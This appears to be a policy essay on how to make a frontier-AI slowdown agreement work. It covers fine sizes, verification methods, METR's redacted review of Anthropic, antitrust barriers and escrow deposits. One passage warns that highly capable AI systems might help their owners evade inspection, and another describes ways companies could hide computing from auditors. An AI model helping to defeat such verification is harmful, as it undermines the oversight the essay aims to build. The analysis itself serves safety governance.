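Suppose that secretly training a stronger model would give a company a lead worth \$60 billion, or 0.2 percent of that market. If auditors catch half of all breaches and make no false accusations, the fine has to exceed \$120 billion to deter the company. Now suppose the company can raise only \$40 billion before it goes bankrupt. A \$120 billion fine would then deter it no more than a \$40 billion one. Even if auditors were certain to catch the company, it would come out \$20 billion ahead. If it had already collected the \$60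 billion in cash, it could pay up to \$100 billion, and a fine that large would deter it only if auditors caught more than 60 percent of breaches.

The contract can reduce the gain from a breach as well as raise the fine. Suppose it bans a company from using or selling the forbidden model if auditors catch it, and that the lessons the company learned from training are worth \$15 billion. If auditors catch three quarters of breaches, the company gains \$15 billion when caught and \$60 billion when not, an average of about \$26 billion. A fine of just over \$35 billion is then enough, which the company can afford. Without the ban, the fine would have to exceed \$80 billion. Signatories can also pay a deposit in advance, so that the money is already available if they breach the contract.

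A fine may not deter a company or state that expects a breach to bring a decisive lead, because that lead could make it powerful enough to refuse to pay. A fine also could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe. If a forbidden training run adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing \$100 trillion, the expected harm is \$1 trillion, 25 times what the company in the example can pay. A fine could still deter the company, but for dangers of this size the agreement has to provide a way to stop a forbidden run before it finishes. Baker and colleagues note that developing a leading model tends to take several months, so inspectors have some time to notice.

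### What inspectors can and cannot see

In their July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI company employees wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The petition later reached 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. The signatories did not specify what they would be pacing, and Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" means in practice.

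Some of the tools exist as designs. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the declared computing produce the models and outputs that the company says it did? Do those models have the required properties, such as passing a test? Can the company account for all the computing in its known data centres? Does it have hidden data centres, or large collections of chips spread across many places? They propose six methods, each of which could address all four questions if fully developed.

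| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from features built into AI chips | What the chips have been running | Security flaws, untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
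| Whistleblowers | Any kind of breach | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Third parties can hardly check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that whistleblower programmes were close to ready, but expected that determined cheats could evade chip logs, network taps and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents one such advance, a way to record an AI cluster's traffic as raw evidence of how its owner used it. The method doesn't cover computing that the owner never declared.

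Inspecting data centres is similarly limited, because finding a building full of chips does not reveal what they are computing, and inspectors may not know about every building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that rogue data centres would be hard to detect, and recommends tracking the chips. A company would struggle to hide a large site from a government that wanted to find it, but a government could help its own companies hide one. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary graphics cards and processors could also be used to break an agreement.

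Most of these methods also work only for large projects. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI as work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Below that scale, inspectors would need more precise methods and might have to monitor consumer hardware. Chip logs and network taps might still work for small uses of an advanced model, but power meters and staff interviews probably would not.

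Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem for a contract that limits computing. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two years after signing, a company could stay within the limit and still train a model that would have needed nine times the limit at the start. To hold capabilities steady, the panel would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level over those two years, which would require knowing how efficient each company's secret algorithms had become.

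A limit on training runs also misses research into better algorithms, much of which AI systems now do. This research consists of many smaller experiments and AI agents writing code, so it may never involve one large run. Larsen and Dean's proposal would cover it, because their logs include experiments and internal use of models as well as training. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year, a delay they consider too short to solve the problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to verify limits on the research itself.

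AI-led research could weaken whistleblowing too. If 50 employees know about a forbidden project and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only 10 employees know, it falls to 18 percent. An agreement could partly make up for this by rewarding whistleblowers and banning employment terms that silence them. Baker and colleagues mention that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

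The most capable systems might also help their owners evade inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands highly capable AI adversaries. An agreement that depends on technical checks would then become less reliable as the danger grew. This is a reason to introduce the checks early and to test them by paying experts to try to evade them.

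### What METR could learn and publish about Anthropic

Outside evaluators can look for signs of progress that computing records do not capture. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

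METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, so an auditor who counted only chips would have missed most of it. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions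 and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration.

A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off.

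Signatories of a safety agreement would face the same difficulty, because the records that prove a company kept its promise may be the ones its rivals most want to read. The companies could agree to accept a shared evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence. If anyone disputes the verdict, a second evaluator could repeat the analysis on the same confidential data. Such access is possible. METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single risk report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But an agreement should not let the inspected company alone decide what the evaluator may disclose to the other signatories.

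METR's work at Anthropic also shows how hard it can be to apply a threshold that looks precise. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. By Cotra's summary, it is met when the company observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the change is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report called it plausible that the overall figure was above 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible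 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it had already met it. Within days Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so the threshold depended on a forecast that only the company could make.

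No fine depended on these judgements. If one had, both sides would have had a reasonable case, because the range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends both above and below 2. A contract has to specify which indicator counts, who calculates it and how certain the evaluator must be. A duty to slow down that begins only when the evaluator is nearly sure that progress has doubled will miss many real cases, so $p$ will be low, while one that begins as soon as doubling is plausible will make more companies slow down unnecessarily, so $q$ will be high.

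### Developers who stay outside the agreement

In the formal contracts model, one refusal cancels the contract for everyone, but a real agreement among AI developers would probably go ahead without some of them. Felstead cites Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could make the world more dangerous if it gave the most careless developers time to close the gap.

How soon an outsider catches up with the signatories depends on the size of their lead. Suppose the signatories are 12 months ahead and agree to work at half speed. The outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 24 months. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a slowdown by US companies alone would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If the outsider slowed to three quarters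 of its former speed, it would need 48 months to catch up.

The signatories could protect themselves with a clause that suspends the limit once an outsider comes within, say, three months of them. At the speeds above, that would happen after 18 months, or after 36 if the outsider slowed down too. The clause makes signing less risky, but a signatory that wants to resume racing has a reason to exaggerate how close an outsider is. The panel should therefore make that estimate, using evidence from all the signatories.

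The agreement could also reproduce the model's veto by taking effect only after every listed developer has signed. Refusing to sign would then no longer let a company race while the others wait. But a company that would rather race than have everyone hold back could block the agreement by not signing. Requiring signatures only from a share of the industry, such as developers that together own 90 percent of advanced AI chips, would take this power away from all but the largest companies. It would also bring back the temptation to stay out while the others sign.

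A law would bind every developer in a country, including those unwilling to sign an agreement, but not foreign developers. Lifland and colleagues suggest it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then extend it internationally. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". A country with a 12-month lead that slowed down modestly would have a year or two to bring others in. If its lead were only three months, developing at half speed would use up that lead in six months, and foreign developers would have to join almost from the start.

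## Checking whether competing developers may lawfully sign

Suppose the leading AI developers agree on a limit to training, an auditor and a fine for whoever exceeds the limit. They compete for the same customers, and competitors who agree to hold back their products usually break antitrust law. This matters even to a company willing to bear the legal costs of preventing a disaster, because US courts do not normally enforce a promise that antitrust law forbids. A signatory could wait until its rivals had slowed down, resume training, and escape the fine by arguing that the contract was illegal.

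### How US law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban many ordinary contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

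Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement that almost always harm customers. They treat these as illegal per se, meaning illegal in themselves, even if the parties had good intentions. The best-known kind is price-fixing, but agreements to limit output also count, because customers pay more when there is less to buy, even if the sellers never discussed a price.

A coordinated pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could well treat it as a limit on output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such limits are "ordinarily condemned" under the per se rule. The NCAA, which runs US college sport, had restricted how many football games colleges could sell to television. The Court applied the rule of reason instead, because a sports league cannot exist unless its competing teams agree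 on some things, but it still struck down the restriction. AI developers would struggle to claim the same exception, because they can sell models without agreeing on anything.

People who lose money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times what they lost (treble damages). Suppose 40 million subscribers pay for AI services, and a jury finds that a year-long pause made each subscription worth \$1 a month less than it would have been. The loss is \$480 million and the damages are \$1.44 billion. Each signatory is liable for the whole sum, and a company that pays it has no right to recover a share from the others. A court can also order the companies to end the agreement, which may worry them more than the damages if they think the pause is preventing a catastrophe.

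In the Prisoner's Dilemma, legal risk lowers the payoff from cooperating. Mutual cooperation is worth only 1 more to each player than mutual defection, so two players who each expect legal costs above 1 will not sign, however good the contract is. For example, a 30 percent chance of a penalty of 4 is an expected cost of 1.2, which is enough to stop them.

### Whether safety counts as a defence

If a court did apply the rule of reason, the developers would want to argue that their pause makes AI safer. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may argue that an agreement improves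 competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Act.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that advanced AI is different in kind because it could cause catastrophic harm, largely to people who are not party to any transaction. The engineers could have made part of the same argument, since most people who drive over a bridge did not hire its designer. The potential harm from AI is greater, but the Court accepted in 1978 that competition may sometimes have bad results and still refused to weigh them.

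The design of the pause may help the developers' case more than the size of the danger does. The engineers' ban covered every project, safe or not. A pause would restrict much less if it started when a model failed a specified test, covered only similar models and ended once the developers fixed the problem. The developers could also present the test as a quality standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. Buyers can hardly judge how safe an AI system is, as Askell and colleagues noted, so a certificate they trusted would let companies compete on safety as well as price. This argument works best for tests that protect the customer and is weaker the more the danger falls on other people.

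Antitrust specialists disagree about how far the law lets competitors cooperate on safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a forum of unnamed experts, one contributor thought that ordinary rule of reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation on safety. Another objected that the antitrust agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against other social benefits, and that accepting safety as a justification could lead to accepting many others.

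### How the form of the agreement changes the risk

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which several developers pause similar work if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead compares versions of the scheme and concludes that stronger commitments carry greater antitrust risk.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | The developer, under public pressure | Low | Rivals can carry on |
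| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor, from test results | Medium | A court may treat the contracts as one agreement |
| Formal mutual agreement | The terms that all the developers signed | High | Possibly illegal per se |

Pausing alone carries the least legal risk because section 1 covers only agreements. A developer that stops work after a bad test result has not made an agreement, even if its rivals see the same result and independently stop too. But they all remain free to continue, which is what produced the social dilemma.

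OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company's unilateral promise could become an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that a commitment only to stop competing might count as unilateral. But assistance presumably requires the rival's consent, and the two companies may then have an agreement to limit output.

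In the version with an auditor, each developer signs a contract with the auditor and makes no promise to its rivals. Felstead finds this more defensible, but a failed test at one company would still stop work at another, just as it would under a direct agreement between them. Separate contracts with five book publishers did not protect Apple in 2015, when a federal appeals court held that it had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among them.

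A drafter could lower the risk further by having the auditor pause a company only when that company's own model fails, and by making each contract take effect whatever the rivals do. But no company with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs would sign such a contract, because it would be bound while its rivals might not be.

### How a working pause resembles a cartel

Firms that fix prices and firms that agree to pause face a similar practical problem, because each firm can profit by secretly breaking the agreement. Lasting cartels therefore tend to monitor their members and punish cheats. Felstead points out that commitment, notice to the other developers, verification and consequences for defection might make a pause work, but would also establish the existence and terms of an unlawful agreement. A plaintiff who obtained the sample contract from the previous section could read in it who must hold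 back, by how much, who checks and the consequences of a breach.

Courts can also infer an agreement without a document. If several companies do something that would be against the interest of any one of them acting alone, judges treat this as a sign that they agreed to it. Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is always against a player's individual interest. So the more convincingly developers explain that pausing alone would hurt them, the harder it becomes for them to claim later that each decided independently.

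The veto in the formal contracts model has the same drawback. A clause that delays the agreement until every listed developer has signed prevents free riding, but it also puts in writing that each company's restraint depends on its rivals' restraint. Leaving such clauses out would hardly be safer, because an informal understanding is just as illegal if a plaintiff can prove it. An informal understanding is also easier to break.

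### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, concerns public statements by the companies' leaders. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money.

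The plaintiffs date most of the alleged agreement to 12 September. Amodei published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together and strengthen its safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied the same day that they agreed. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

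Much of the case depends on an antitrust waiver that nobody has granted. In the essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies, or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Stan reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a good reason not to ask publicly whether a safety agreement would be lawful.

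So far these are allegations, and the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They will have to prove that the companies committed to a common plan. Executives' public statements that the industry should slow down are weaker evidence of such a plan than an agreement on a limit, a date or a penalty would be. US courts also protect companies that lobby together for new laws, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

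Public remarks can still help a case survive a motion to dismiss. In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit that accused four US airlines of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered. The judge relied partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". American and Southwest later settled for a combined \$60 million.

The *Buist* plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The press had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026, and no court has found that the four companies made an agreement.

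### The European rule

Developers that sell in the European Union also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" as an example, which closely describes a pause. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Agreements that break Article 101 are void, so no signatory could collect a penalty under one.

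The treaty also exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must promote technical or economic progress or improve production or distribution, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions, and must prove that it does if someone challenges it.

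The exemption gives developers an argument that they lack in the United States. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among makers of washing machines to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. Commission guidelines from 2023 accept such wider benefits if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the buyers. People who use AI would be among those whom a pause protects, so this condition might not be hard to meet. It would be harder to show that a pause promotes technical progress, because AI developers would be delaying their most advanced products rather than giving up their least efficient ones, as the washing-machine makers did.

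### Sharing safety information instead of pausing

Developers already cooperate in ways that leave them free to compete. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic also evaluated each other's models that year. Felstead notes that they used only publicly released models, possibly because they feared working on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

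A company that learns from a rival how criminals are misusing its models can fix the problem and still choose what to release and when. Because the exchange doesn't limit output, a court would probably judge it under the rule of reason. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, said they did not expect properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information to cause antitrust problems. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI developers likewise have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

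The legal risk grows if companies exchange information that helps them coordinate commercially. A company can learn a great deal about a rival's plans from its training schedules, computing budgets and release dates, but little from a description of a software flaw. Someone verifying a pause would need those same schedules, budgets and dates. A common precaution is to give them only to an independent auditor, who tells the other companies only whether the signatory complied.

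Sharing information may change what the companies want, though it does not force any of them to hold back. In the race experiment described earlier, playing safe together was worthwhile only if the danger was large enough. Shared test results could persuade developers that the danger is that large, and some might then want a joint slowdown that they had seen no benefit in before.

### Guidance and advance approval

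The least drastic way to allow for a pause is for the Justice Department and the FTC to announce how they would treat one. From 2000 until December 2024, their guidelines explained how they would judge joint projects between competitors and described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated. On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into whether to issue new ones. A former FTC general counsel called the inquiry "timely and welcome" in a comment for the Mercatus Center. According to Felstead, several commenters asked the agencies to protect joint safety work by AI developers. Felstead would like new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. In November, most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce forum still said that some guidance would help.

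A company can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC about a specific plan. In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge the conduct the company has proposed. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Replies are often slow, and one contributor to the forum asked for "prompt (!)" ones. The agencies can answer faster when they choose to. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about joint health projects within seven days.

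One of the Chamber's contributors preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because guidance is easier to amend or withdraw once it becomes outdated. Another favoured existing law and a review letter but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

Neither guidance nor a letter would have prevented *Buist v. Anthropic*, though, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the agencies' views. So can state attorneys general. A favourable letter removes one likely opponent and helps the company in court, but the company could still face years of litigation.

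### Exemptions, and the case against them

Only Congress can remove the threat of private suits, and Felstead describes two existing laws it could build on. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that respond to a specific safety trigger, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would protect the sharing of safety research, but not an agreement to pause.

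Proposals for an exemption therefore differ widely in what they would permit. Amodei's waiver would cover certain conversations, so a company could discuss dangers and possible remedies with its rivals, but it would still face section 1 if they then agreed on a limit. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that, at one point earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

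The requests have met distrust. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls them "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides real leadership. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

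This distrust is well founded. One of the Chamber's contributors warned of a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. A well-known example reached the Supreme Court in 1988. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to defeat a proposal to approve plastic pipes, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers claimed that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, but they also stood to lose sales if plastic was approved.

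A slowdown could protect AI companies in the same way, which is what critics mean by "digging a moat". The sample contract in the previous section limits each company to three times the computation of its own largest model. If the leader's largest model used ten times as much computation as a smaller rival's, the leader's limit would be ten times as high, and the contract would stop the rival from catching up. A single limit for all companies would avoid this. Even then, the companies would save on computing and research while their customers waited longer for better products, so they could profit from a pause that did nothing for safety.

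Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in *Buist*, argues more broadly that letting "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies control AI safety could itself end in disaster. This objection applies even to a sincere agreement, since the companies would be deciding among themselves how much risk everyone else should bear.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to allow safety cooperation while keeping the core principles of competition law. The critics' examples suggest that an exemption could require a common limit, open membership for smaller developers, a published trigger, an expiry date and a government observer at every meeting, and leave prices and customers fully subject to antitrust law. These would make abuse harder, but an official would still have to judge whether a pause was necessary or just profitable.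 Almost nobody in the Chamber's forum wanted Congress to write a special exemption.

US law already has one procedure of this type, in the Defense Production Act. The president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that act under an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement that restricts competition less would not serve the purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to limit production would stretch the law considerably. President Trump has also rejected the AI leaders' calls for regulation.

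### A legal duty to pause

If a law required developers to stop when their models crossed certain capability thresholds, they would not need an agreement with each other. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. Alaga and Schuett also describe a version of their scheme in which the law requires the tests and pauses. One contributor to the Chamber's forum rejected an exemption, arguing that the public needs rules set in advance because the major developers have already shown that their incentives do not lead them to prevent the risks on their own.

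The law would have to require a pause, not merely encourage one. If it left the trigger or the length of the pause to the industry, developers would again have to make agreements with each other to settle those terms. Similarly, if a law set a limit on training and the largest developers privately agreed on a lower one, they would be safe in obeying the legal limit, but a plaintiff could still sue them over the extra restriction.

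## Finding someone to enforce an agreement between companies

Suppose three AI companies have found a lawful way to limit training, and one trains a model beyond the limit. In a simulation, the program would deduct a fine from the violator immediately. Real companies need an enforcer that can make the violator pay or stop, and it has to act before the new model gives the violator a decisive lead. Possible enforcers differ in what they can impose, how quickly they can act and who must ask them to act.

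### Damages and the rule against penalties

A court that finds a breach of contract normally orders the violator to pay what the other side lost. The parties can also agree on a sum beforehand. Under section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law that judges often follow, that sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss is to prove. US courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

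The fine in a forcing contract is likely to be a penalty in this sense, because the drafter bases it on what a defector could gain, not on what others would lose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary damages would be enough if the court caught every defector. A defector gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so paying 2 in damages would leave the defector worse off. But if the victim can prove only 40 percent of breaches, the defector expects to pay 0.8 and still profits. The payment would have to exceed 2.5 to deter defection. A US court could refuse to enforce a payment of that size, because each breach still causes a loss of only 2.

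Courts are more willing to enforce damages agreed in advance when a loss is hard to prove, as it would be if a rival secretly trained a stronger model. The signatories could commission an estimate of the business each would lose and write that figure into the contract.

English law is looser. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. In a companion case, the Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave so others could park. AI companies have an obvious interest in deterring breaches of a safety agreement, so they might choose English law for their contract. Nobody knows whether judges would apply the same reasoning to a fine of tens of billions of dollars.

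Contract damages also leave out most of the harm. If a forbidden model caused a disaster, most of the victims would not have signed the agreement, and outsiders usually can't sue on a contract unless the signatories meant to give them that right. They may be able to sue under tort law, which covers wrongful injuries, but usually only after the harm has happened. Amodei wants to keep this liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

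Even a winning case may come too late, because a US civil case that goes to trial often takes more than two years, and a company could build several generations of models in that time. Courts also generally won't enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law.

### Ordering a company to stop

A court can act faster by issuing an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, a US judge can issue a temporary order within days. The company asking for the order has to show that it is likely to win the case, that money could not repair the harm, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. The signatories can help by stating in the contract that a forbidden training run would cause irreparable harm, though judges may disagree.

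If the violator ignores the injunction, the judge can impose fines that grow every day until it obeys. The rule against penalties does not limit these fines, because the court sets them itself. An injunction is therefore the most useful remedy a court can offer the signatories.

A court order to stop a training run still depends on somebody finding the run and complaining in time. The judge would have to halt a very expensive project on disputed technical evidence. Federal courts also usually require the applicant to put up security in case the order turns out to be wrong. If stopping the run costs the accused company \$50 million a day, security to cover a month would be \$1.5 billion.

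The other signatories may also decide not to complain. A violator could offer them access to the forbidden model if they dropped the case, much as Schelling's house seller could buy off the third party. The contract could prevent such a deal by giving an independent body the right to sue.

### Money that the companies hand over in advance

The companies can avoid much of the delay by each depositing money with a neutral escrow agent before anyone has broken the agreement. The agent returns a company's deposit if an auditor certifies that the company complied, and pays it out if the auditor certifies a breach. A company that disputes the finding has to sue to get its money back, so slow courts no longer favour the violator.

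A performance bond works similarly, except that a bank or insurer promises to pay and then recovers the money from the company. For a bond of tens of billions of dollars, the issuer would probably demand collateral worth about as much as the bond. Another option is a standby letter of credit, under which a bank pays when it receives a specified document, such as the auditor's certificate. Under the usual banking rules, the bank has five working days to examine the document, and courts rarely block payment except for fraud.

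These devices make payment faster, but the rule against penalties still applies. Section 356 also covers bonds, so a company could sue to recover whatever it had paid beyond the actual loss. Drafters can reduce this risk by making the payment a price rather than a punishment, like the exit fee described earlier. Businesses already agree to very large fees of this kind, such as the \$1 billion Adobe paid the software company Figma in 2023 after their planned merger collapsed. But judges look at what a payment does as well as what the contract calls it, so an exit fee that nobody could sensibly choose to pay may still count as a penalty.

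Suppose each of the three companies deposits \$36 billion for two years. In the earlier example of a ban on using forbidden models, auditors caught three quarters of breaches and a violator gained about \$26 billion on average. Losing the deposit three times out of four would cost a violator \$27 billion on average, so cheating would leave it slightly worse off.

An honest company gets its deposit back but can't use the money in the meantime. If it borrows at 9 percent and the agent invests the deposit in government bonds that pay 4 percent, the arrangement costs it 5 percent, or \$1.8 billion, a year. The total is \$3.6 billion, so the company will sign only if it expects the agreement to be worth more than that. Depositing its own shares would cost less, but they might lose much of their value when news of a breach came out.

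If a forfeited deposit goes to the other two companies, each gets \$18 billion, which gives them a strong reason to press the auditor for a guilty verdict. If it goes to a public fund, they have less reason to do so, but all three companies might later agree to cancel the contract and take back their deposits. The escrow instructions could prevent this by requiring the consent of someone who has no stake in the money. The escrow agent should also keep the deposits until the auditor has checked the final months.

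### Auditors, insurers and suppliers of computing power

The escrow agent relies entirely on the auditor. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

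An evaluator who could trigger the loss of \$36 billion would have some of that power without a government. But once the deposit was gone, the company would have nothing more to lose by continuing its forbidden run. The contract could preserve the company's incentive to stop by taking part of the deposit immediately and more for each week the run continued.

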